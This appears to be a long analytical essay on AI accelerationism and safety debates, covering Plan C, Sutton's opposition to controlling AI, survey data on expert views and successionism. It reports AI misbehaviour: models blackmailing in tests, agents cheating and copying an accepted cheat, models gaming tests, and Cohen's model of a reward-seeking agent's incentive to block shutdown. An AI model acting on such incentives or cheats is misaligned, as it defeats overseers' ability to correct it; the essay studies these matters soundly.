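Vaid's results even partly support the case against central control. One automatic check assigned the "accepted" label, so a single mistake by this central authority encouraged every agent that saw the label to cheat. A world with one AI developer would be exposed to this kind of error on a much larger scale, with no rival to notice it.

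In November 2026, a dispute arose over a milder form of central control. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises a strategy that Scott Alexander calls Plan C. Under this plan, companies that care about alignment would race as far ahead as possible, then pause just before AI became dangerous. They would use their lead to make it safe and release it just before less careful companies caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander would still prefer a global pause.

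Buterin objects that Plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalist plans to dominate AI, because people on both sides think they are the good guys. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that trusted itself tried to take the lead, they would create the race that Plan C is meant to win.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin also expects Plan C to create mistrust among the careful companies. He would rather split up models' weights and give more people access to open-weight AI. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also calls for cryptographic checks and international oversight.

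A lead in AI can still protect people if it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. In December 2026, US agencies and technology companies urged a rapid move to new cryptography. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Releasing the most capable models openly right away would deprive defenders of the time they need for repairs.

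Both strategies could also end with AI in charge, whether a leading company hands over control deliberately or people lose it gradually through competition. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the alternatives to letting AIs take charge are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence. Verdon and Andreessen would reject that option, while Buterin's soft pause would postpone the decision by a year or two.

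## What advocates say and do about alignment research

Advocates of rapid AI development disagree about alignment research almost as much as they do about human survival. Some think trying to control AI is wrong, or that worrying about dangerous AI helps create it. Others treat alignment as part of making a product work, or want to fund it because unpredictable AI would hold them back.

| Stance | Holder | Reason | Action |
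|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it as wrong | Richard Sutton | Controlling AI resembles controlling people | Co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience |
| Suspect it as harmful | Guillaume Verdon | People who dwell on doom help to bring it about | Started e/acc as a counterweight to safety-focused critics |
| Absorb it as engineering | Mechanize | Faults appear gradually, and developers can fix them | Advertises a $500,000 job writing tests for misaligned behaviour |
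| Fund it as a condition of going fast | The Trump administration | The military can't rely on AI that it can't predict | Called for a research programme in its AI Action Plan |

### Sutton's case for cooperation

Besides arguing that AI will succeed humanity, Sutton argues against trying to control it. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, puts the idea in a few words: "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people". The argument goes roughly like this:

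1. People have different goals, and they can live together without anybody giving them all the same ones.
2. They do so by cooperating. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes "decentralized cooperation" as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit.
3. Attempts to control people from the centre come from fear. Sutton's examples are speech restrictions and tariffs.
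4. Advanced AIs will have goals of their own, so people should cooperate with them too.

According to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, Sutton counts calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as centralized control.

Sutton had made a fuller case at a Toronto conference in 2023, which Rifat summarises in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to choose an AI's goals. He said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since people with different values get along. He also said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He asked researchers to consider treating some AIs as citizens.

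If AIs can have interests, Sutton is right that people shouldn't simply override them. But most alignment researchers are trying to influence what an AI wants rather than force it to act against its wishes. Developers can't avoid this influence, because any training method gives a system some tendencies and not others, and if they don't choose an AI's goals, they leave those goals to chance.

Sutton also groups alignment research with a pause on AI development, but only the pause needs an authority to enforce it. A hundred independent laboratories could study alignment without one. His comparison with tariffs therefore hardly bears on the research. It is an argument against some regulations, but even free societies have central rules against murder and require drivers to pass a test.

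The biggest gap in the argument is that cooperation requires an AI that wants to cooperate. People keep agreements because they care about each other, need each other or fear punishment. An AI far more capable than its makers might not need or fear them, so its cooperation would depend on whether it cared about them. Alignment researchers are trying to ensure that it does.

Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, explains why the kind of system that Sutton helped to invent might not cooperate. An agent that learns to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can confidently do so, and this requires blocking human control. A simple model shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward a day, and people have a probability h of switching it off each day. If it values tomorrow's reward at γ times today's,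 its expected total is:

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With h at 1% and γ at 0.999, V is about 91. If the agent could remove the risk of being switched off, V would be 1,000. Even if a failed attempt meant losing everything, the agent would expect to gain by trying whenever its chance of success was above about 9%. With γ at 0.5, V is 1.98 with the risk and 2 without it, so the agent would expect to gain only if its chance of success was more than 99%.

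One remedy Cohen discusses is myopia, which means making an agent short-sighted in this way. Others are pessimism, where the agent expects the worst from unfamiliar actions, and imitation of what a human would do. Cohen's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Sutton's. Cohen thinks these remedies unavoidably make a system less capable, so companies that adopt them will fall behind unless countries coordinate.

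Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who spoke with Sutton in Toronto, said that history has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But the first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries, for food rather than out of hostility.

A more promising approach would give AIs an incentive to cooperate. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, provided that developers shape both the AIs' motives and the options open to them. Laws do something similar for people, since a would-be thief who expects to be caught may never steal. On this view, very different minds can cooperate, but only after a lot of alignment research.

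Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, will make some of that research harder. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says that the company wants to build agents that learn continuously from experience "rather than from us". If an agent keeps changing after its release, earlier tests are less useful for predicting how it will behave a year later.

### Two-way alignment

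The philosopher Benjamin Bratton criticises alignment without rejecting it. In his lecture *After Alignment* (2023), he points to a tension between two popular complaints, that AI is too much like us because it reproduces human biases and that it is too little like us because it doesn't share human values. He thinks both can be true if alignment goes in two directions, with AI adapting to social norms and society also evolving in response to AI.

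Bratton compares AI to the telescope, which changed people's idea of their place in the universe. If astronomers had insisted that telescopes confirm what people believed in 1600, they would have learned much less. Similarly, an AI that only reflects current opinion can't correct it. Bratton calls ethics and alignment together "necessary but insufficient", a very different position from Sutton's.

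In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose "institutional alignment" as an alternative to training on human feedback, where people judge a model's answers. They compare that training to a parent correcting a child and say it can't scale to billions of agents. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and they suggest giving AI agents similar roles. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and AIs in different branches of government might check each other. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also expect advanced AI to arrive as societies of agents, which people must learn to govern and live among.

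Recent experiments with groups of agents support part of this. When Srinivasan and colleagues put one agent in charge of safety, its team did better, so roles matter. But in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, while most other agents in the same role did. Courts also depend on judges who mostly want to apply the law. Institutions can make up for some badly aligned agents, but probably not if most agents are badly aligned.

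Other writers have taken up the idea that people should adapt as well, but they mean different things by it. In *On Reverse Alignment*, Scully (2026) describes a coalition of 27 experts who want to redesign institutions so that people benefit from AI, a goal compatible with any amount of alignment research. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) goes further, saying that humanity should align itself with AI's needs, and Verdon wants human culture to help machines persist.

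Adapting to a technology isn't always an improvement. Many cities adapted to the car by pushing pedestrians off the streets. If the only goal were a good fit between AI and society, people could achieve it by giving up whatever the AI didn't value. Anyone who favours two-way alignment therefore has to say which human interests people should not give up.

### Verdon on hyperstition

A hyperstition is an idea that becomes more likely to come true because people believe or repeat it. The word comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that included Nick Land. Verdon applies it to safety-focused critics, whom he calls doomers. He told Manifold that "we tend to hyperstition the outcomes we think about", and that AI doom would be much less likely if people stopped thinking about it.

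He gives several reasons. He says that brains steer the world towards the futures they predict. In his account, people who study terrible viruses explore designs close to the worst ones, and then one leaks from a laboratory. He thinks Anthropic did something similar when it trained models on cyberattacks. He also says that fear of AI led people to found Anthropic, which he believes is now close to creating the single dominant AI that everyone should fear. Finally, he expects threats against machines to provoke conflict with them.

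This is partly true. Musk says he started OpenAI because he was worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. Claude's break-ins of 2026 took place during tests of how well it could hack.

But people can also prevent an outcome because they predicted it. In the 1990s programmers feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, so they spent years fixing them, and little went wrong. Whether fear makes an outcome more likely depends on how people respond to it. Founding a rival AI company may add to the danger, while properly isolating a test environment reduces it.

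All of Verdon's reasons concern what people do. Researchers have been studying another way that talk of doom could come true, which involves the models themselves:

1. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet.
2. The collection includes science fiction about murderous computers, and research papers about how AIs might deceive people.
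3. When a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do.
4. If most AIs in its training text behave badly, it may predict bad behaviour and then carry it out.

Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for why its models blackmailed people in tests. To find out whether such text causes bad behaviour, researchers have to train otherwise similar models on different text.

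### The pretraining experiments

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9% of the documents. For the remaining two, they used ordinary text with roughly 1% invented documents mixed in. These documents, which ranged from news articles to film plots, described AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

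The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered the situations based on articles and podcasts, but not those based on textbooks, which tested whether any effect carried over to new cases. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

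| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AIs choosing badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AIs choosing well added | 9% | 6% |

The text does affect the model, as the hyperstition theory predicts, but the harm from extra bad examples is much less clear than the benefit from good ones. The harm didn't carry over to new situations. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the model that read the bad stories may have had no preference.

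The models then went through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra bad stories did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

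The good stories also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of basic training. After post-training, a model trained this way chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on the stories throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model with little extra training. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

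Anthropic researchers had found a similar effect in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents which said that Claude often games its tests, and the models became more likely to behave badly in related ways. Further training removed the worst of this behavior.

These experiments support Verdon's general idea, but not his advice. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding stories about AIs that behave well helped far more. It is also easier for a developer to add 1% of helpful text than for everyone else to stop discussing a danger. In many of these stories, an AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Writing them requires careful thought about what could go wrong, and the researchers took their test situations from the writings of safety-focused critics. They also thank a team called Hyperstition for supplying hundreds of thousands of hopeful stories.

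The results have important limits. The models were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is much simpler than acting as an agent for hours, and they were far smaller than today's leading models. The researchers couldn't afford to train each version several times to see how much the results varied by chance. They also didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. In another experiment, the good stories did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Hopeful stories may give a model a better start, but there is little reason to think their effect would survive training that rewards the opposite behavior.

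### How alignment work became product development

Some advocates see alignment as ordinary engineering. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss why AI is "best understood as code", which suggests that a misbehaving AI has a bug for programmers to fix. Training on human feedback is the best example of alignment work that companies have adopted as ordinary engineering.

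In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give AI goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second system, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The robot then practised to earn high scores and learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

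OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 tended to continue a piece of text, whereas the new model did what the user asked. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method. Training on human feedback made chatbots useful to millions of people, but it also rewards answers that people like, which aren't always true or safe, and this is one reason chatbots flatter their users.

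Mechanize, whose founders think predictions of doom are unfalsifiable, sells training environments to AI labs. Its advertisement in the notes to Verdon's Manifold interview offers an engineer $500,000 to build tests for misaligned behaviour, which suggests that AI labs are willing to pay for such tests.

### Paying for safety in order to go fast

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about winning the AI race, but it also calls for breakthroughs in three areas of alignment research. These are interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and robustness (keeping a model working properly when its input is unusual or hostile). The plan says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.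 It recommends a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as well as events where academics test AI systems for weaknesses, but sets no budget for this work.

The plan calls for this research to make AI more reliable, and doesn't mention an AI takeover. A tool that reveals a model's hidden reasoning works the same way whatever the motive for building it. The motive matters more if the research finds a serious problem, because someone who funds safety in order to go faster has a weaker reason to slow down when the safety work fails.

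Such funding can be fragile, as it was at OpenAI. Bratton's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, commissioned a wooden effigy of "unaligned" AI for a company retreat and set it on fire. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a superintelligence alignment team that he co-led. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, had left. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

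Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, which says safe superintelligence will be its only product. In 2024 it raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen's firm, a16z. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 from a group that included Anthropic. So investors will fund safety research, at least when they expect it to produce a profitable company.

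Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is confident that people can deal with the technical risks of AI, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" (quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*).

### Whether alignment work mainly speeds up AI

Some safety-focused critics distrust this funding because they think alignment research mainly makes AI more capable. Customers won't pay for a model that ignores instructions, so fixing that problem brings in money for the next, more powerful model. Bratton makes a similar point approvingly, crediting alignment researchers with scaling laws and the method of training models on human feedback. Scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, gave companies a reason to spend billions on larger models.

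These two cases are strong evidence that alignment researchers can speed up AI development, but other alignment work has had the opposite effect. The hopeful stories slightly lowered models' test scores, and Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5 less usable with the early alignment exercises. Cohen's remedies would make agents less capable by design.

Companies adopt alignment methods more readily when the methods improve their products. Most methods in wide use therefore also made AI more useful, which makes alignment research as a whole look more like capability research than it is. This preference also limits what adoption by companies can achieve, because customers give a company little reason to pay for a method that slows its model and only prevents a rare disaster.

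A method that speeds up AI can still reduce the overall risk. Suppose that P(doom) would be 20% when superintelligence arrives, and that each extra year of safety research beforehand would cut that risk by a tenth. A method that brought superintelligence forward by six months would raise the risk to about 21% through lost research time, but it would still be worth having if it directly lowered the risk by more than one percentage point. Nobody has reliable figures for training on human feedback, so neither its critics nor its defenders can show whether it passes this test. Methods that reduce risk without making AI more useful pass easily, but they are also the most likely to need money from governments or charities.

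## How common each view is and why people hold it

The prominence of Sutton, Verdon and Andreessen doesn't show how many people agree with them. Researchers have surveyed AI experts several times about extinction and safety work. Nobody seems to have asked a proper sample of those experts whether they would accept AI replacing humanity, so claims about how many would are mostly guesswork.

### AI researchers on extinction and safety

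The best-known figures date from October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people they reached. Respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three versions that the researchers assigned at random:

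| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. All of these figures cover more than extinction, since a respondent who expected AI to rule over people permanently would have counted that too.

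The wording also affected the answers. The median estimate of the chance that humanity ends because people lose control of AI was twice the median for AI ending humanity in any way. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because the broader one also includes other cases, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus.

Some researchers object to surveying experts in this way. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many other sceptics also declined, the median risk estimates are too high.

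AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that runs it, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers responding in disproportionate numbers. It is weaker support for the 5% itself, because people who have barely considered a question are less likely to answer it reliably.

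Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% chose a faster one, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one. The 16% who chose "much faster" are the nearest thing to a count of accelerationists among researchers at the time. Most respondents, 70%, wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Since 38% and 70% add up to more than 100%, some researchers apparently wanted both faster AI and more safety work. A small majority, 54%, thought the alignment problem was at least very important, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

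The results look very different when researchers are asked to name the one thing that most worries them about AI. In a summer 2024 survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The team analysed 4,260 responses, which came from about 4% of the people it invited. The response rate it reports is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

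The 3% is consistent with the median of 5%, because somebody can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But the 3% suggests that few AI researchers think about extinction much unless someone raises the subject.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the reasons behind these opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. The table shows how many agreed with some of the statements:

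| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
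| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. These opinions are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. Outright hostility to safety work was rare among them, though advocates such as Verdon often express it.

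Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want human-level AI sooner and to think they could switch it off, while those who saw it as an agent that might escape control wanted to wait. The first group also knew less about alignment research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the usual term for Häggström's point about self-protection and resources.

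Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism is weak, and the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned participants a short text, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. People learn little about a subject from a few minutes' reading, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings would probably have had more effect.

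The most recent expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers nearer-term dangers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths but also a loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so these answers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Like all the other answers above, they predate the break-ins of summer 2026, so they can't show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

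### Who would accept replacement

A commenter on Scott Alexander's January 2024 post *Should The Future Be Human?* wrote that 5 to 10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The commenter gave no source, and the figure does not appear in the post itself.

Andrew Critch's estimate, which Hendrycks relies on, is higher, at about 15% in total. Critch at least works in the field and talks to such people, but he didn't survey them. The two estimates may not be independent, since both come from circles where people often discuss this danger and probably repeat one another's guesses.

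Other testimony shows that some people hold the view, but not how many. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told Canada's parliament that some people in the industry "want to see humanity replaced by AI", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He mentioned many public comments like this but gave no number. He also named more ordinary motives, including money and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people hold the view but that they occupy "stations of great influence".

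Attendance at Faggella's symposiums is also hard to interpret. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the New York event, and concludes that the view isn't a fringe one. But the event was invitation-only, and some guests wanted to enhance humanity and preserve some version of it. One speaker wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told them this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

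About a hundred people attended the San Francisco event. Even if all had been AI researchers who favoured replacement, they would have equalled only 0.5% of the roughly 20,000 authors Grace and colleagues contacted. The true share could be far higher, because most people who hold a view never go to a symposium about it, or lower, because people also attend out of curiosity.

The closest thing to a measure of support for AI replacing humans is Field's finding that 57% of experts think some AIs may have welfare that matters. That belief is one premise of the case for replacement, but people can hold it without supporting replacement, just as most people who care about animal welfare don't want animals to replace us. Hendrycks claims in AI Frontiers that many AI developers lean utilitarian, but that doesn't show they support replacement either.

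Lanier's point about influence may matter more than any percentage. A single chief executive who accepted replacement could have a great effect, while 10% of all AI researchers would have little if none of them ran a company or trained a leading model.

### The public

The public is much less enthusiastic about AI than the people who build it. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 56% of American AI experts expected AI's long-term effect to be good, compared with 17% of the public. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found less optimism in both groups but a similar gap, with 33% of 76 practitioners and 10% of 212 members of the public taking a favourable view. They recruited through university email lists and social media, so their sample is less reliable than Pew's. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits,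 compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 British government survey.

Many people also support action against the risk of extinction, at least in principle. In July 2023, the pollster YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing that risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed with the same statement. However, neither survey told respondents what reducing the risk might require them to give up, such as earlier cures for disease.

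These polls didn't ask about replacement. Vox's reporter expects the average person to find it repugnant, which is probably right if replacement means everyone dies. People might answer differently about a slow change in which their descendants chose to become something else.

### Kulveit's explanation

Why would anyone who builds AI welcome the end of humanity? Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an answer in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He treats ideas as things that compete to spread, and an idea can do well in that competition whether or not it is true. His account goes like this:

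1. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they carry on anyway.
2. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so these people feel a painful conflict. The prospect of becoming obsolete adds to it, as does the clash between fear of AI and a lifelong experience that technology makes life better.
3. The mind tries to reduce such conflicts, so people welcome ideas that resolve them.
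4. People keep recombining old ideas, and the combinations that relieve the conflict best spread furthest. The ingredients include contempt for humans as "just apes", the charge of speciesism, the comparison of AIs with children, and the belief that succession is inevitable.
5. The result is successionism, in which the builder is a hero on the right side of history and the future will be good.

Kulveit adds that AIs may help spread the ideology, because chatbots that claim to be conscious win sympathy and attention from their users.

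The account fits Hugo de Garis well, since he wanted to build godlike machines even though he expected a terrible war over them. It fits Hans Moravec less well, because when he welcomed "mind children" in 1988, machines were so far from human intelligence that he had little reason to feel guilty about building them.

The first step may also be wrong about many researchers. Most of Field's respondents barely knew one of the central arguments for AI risk, so it could hardly have caused them much distress. Field surveyed mainly academics, though, and staff at the leading companies probably know the arguments better. One commenter on Kulveit's essay similarly objected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume from the start that progress is good.

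Kulveit says successionism is one of the less common ways to resolve the conflict. Builders can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build advanced AI first. The theory could therefore explain LeCun's or Amodei's views as easily as Sutton's, and it doesn't predict which view a given person will adopt.

Simpler explanations that don't require an inner conflict could explain why people in AI are more favourable to it than everybody else. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to choose a career in it, and those who stay earn a lot of money.

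Successionism could be true even if Kulveit is right about where it comes from. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe because the thought is comforting, and the belief is still true. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, though he also calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and lists counterarguments in an appendix. Those counterarguments have to be judged separately from his account of the view's origins. One is that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so succession would require force or trickery.

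The same reasoning applies to people who warn of doom. Those who believe that AI will probably kill everyone, and that only a small group understands this, can also see themselves as heroes. Fear attracts attention, and someone who gave up a career to work on safety would find it painful to conclude that the danger was never real. A commenter told Kulveit that he could have written much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has "somewhat overlapping concerns about the doom memeplex" (the cluster of ideas around AI doom) and accepted that he should have used several examples.

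He advises being suspicious of any surprisingly neat answer that makes you the hero. That is sensible for accelerationists and safety researchers alike, but it is only a reason to recheck their reasoning, which may turn out to be right or wrong.

### How to find out

A survey could settle much of this if researchers separated questions that people usually run together:

- How likely is it that AI will cause the death of all humans by 2100? How likely is it that humans will survive but permanently lose control?
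- Would it be good or bad if AIs replaced humans after everyone had freely chosen to have no children? What if the AIs killed people?
- Would the answer change if the AIs had no conscious experience?
- Should developers go ahead if most people objected?

The researchers would need a list that included staff at the leading AI companies as well as published authors, and an invitation that didn't reveal the topic. Anonymity would matter more than usual, since Vox's reporter had to promise not to name anyone except the main speakers in order to attend the New York symposium. With a random sample, about 670 answers would be enough to measure a share of 7.5% to within two percentage points. A low response rate could still bias the result, however many people answered.

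Rare opinions are also easy to overcount. If 3% of researchers favoured replacement and another 3% chose that answer by mistake or as a joke, the result would be 6%, twice the true figure. Repeating the question later with the opposite wording would catch many of these false answers.

Testing Kulveit's theory would take longer, because researchers would have to question the same people before they joined an AI company and again a few years later. If he is right, some of them should become more favourable to succession after they start building AI. If people who favour succession choose to work in AI, they should already hold that view when first questioned. The same study could follow people who join safety organisations, to see whether their P(doom) rises once their work depends on it.

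## How advocates and safety-focused critics argue with each other

Some AI researchers want both faster progress and more safety work. Public arguments about AI leave little room for them, partly because the names each side uses for the other hide mixed positions.

### Four labels

"Doomer" began as a name for people who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. Advocates now use it for people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, some of whom have accepted the label. Because the word suggests certainty, it makes moderate probabilities hard to discuss. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone expects humanity to survive, but many advocates still call that person a doomer.

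"Decel", short for decelerationist, is e/acc slang that suggests hostility to technology in general. It poorly describes the podcaster Nathan Labenz, who wants people to embrace self-driving cars. In *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs and navigating the growing rift*, he explains that a car built for one purpose won't "start doing science one day by surprise". The label makes it hard to discuss speeding up one kind of AI while slowing another.

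The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesist" in 1970, before Larry Page used it against Musk. Calling someone speciesist in an argument about AI changes the subject from whether people will survive to whether wanting them to survive is prejudiced. Torres uses "pro-extinctionist" both for people who would accept replacement by AI and for people who want humans to transform themselves. This makes consent hard to discuss, because the same word covers someone who would like an optional brain implant and someone who would let a machine kill everybody.

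### Leahy against Verdon

In February 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, for almost three hours. In the chapter list of ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), the chapter on AI starts an hour in and lasts about five minutes. The longest chapter, at 36 minutes, is about institutions and regulation.

Verdon mainly argued that civilisation survives by growing and adapting, so central control and too much legislation endanger it. Leahy's main argument was that some technology will eventually be powerful enough for one mistake to kill everyone, and that a civilisation which only accelerates will reach that point unprepared. He considered AI the most pressing example, but said that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons.

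According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's critical account, Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned, and Verdon took about ten minutes to respond. They then discussed a device that could destroy the universe, and later what would happen if humanity met dangerous aliens. The first example assumes that a technology would be fatal and the second that weakness would be, so the two men still needed to show which danger AI resembles.

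Viewers argued about who had the burden of proof. Some used Nick Bostrom's analogy, in which inventing is like drawing marbles from an urn and a black marble destroys the civilisation that draws it. One commenter suggested that Verdon's best argument is that nobody has drawn a black marble since the Industrial Revolution, so critics should prove that one exists before anyone slows down.

The record is weaker evidence than it looks. If people start with no idea what share of the marbles are black and then draw 100 safe ones, a standard rule of probability puts their chance of drawing another 100 safely at 101/201, or about 50%. Also, nobody would survive drawing a black marble, so every surviving civilisation has a perfect record. But neither point shows that AI is a black marble, and the viewer complained that Leahy argued as though it were.

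The two men also disagreed about values, at least at first. Leahy pushed Verdon's praise of growth to its extreme to show that growth can't be the only thing that matters. The viewer thought this unfair, since the same method would prove that anyone who wants to stop AI must favour human extinction, which would also stop AI. A commenter replied that stopping AI is only a means, whereas Verdon seemed to treat growth as the end itself.

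The commenter is right about the difference, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth are not the only things he values for their own sake. After that, Leahy's extreme case no longer refuted Verdon's position, but Verdon still needed to say what else he valued and how much growth he would give up for it. Mowshowitz thinks Verdon kept moving between reasonable claims and much stronger ones.

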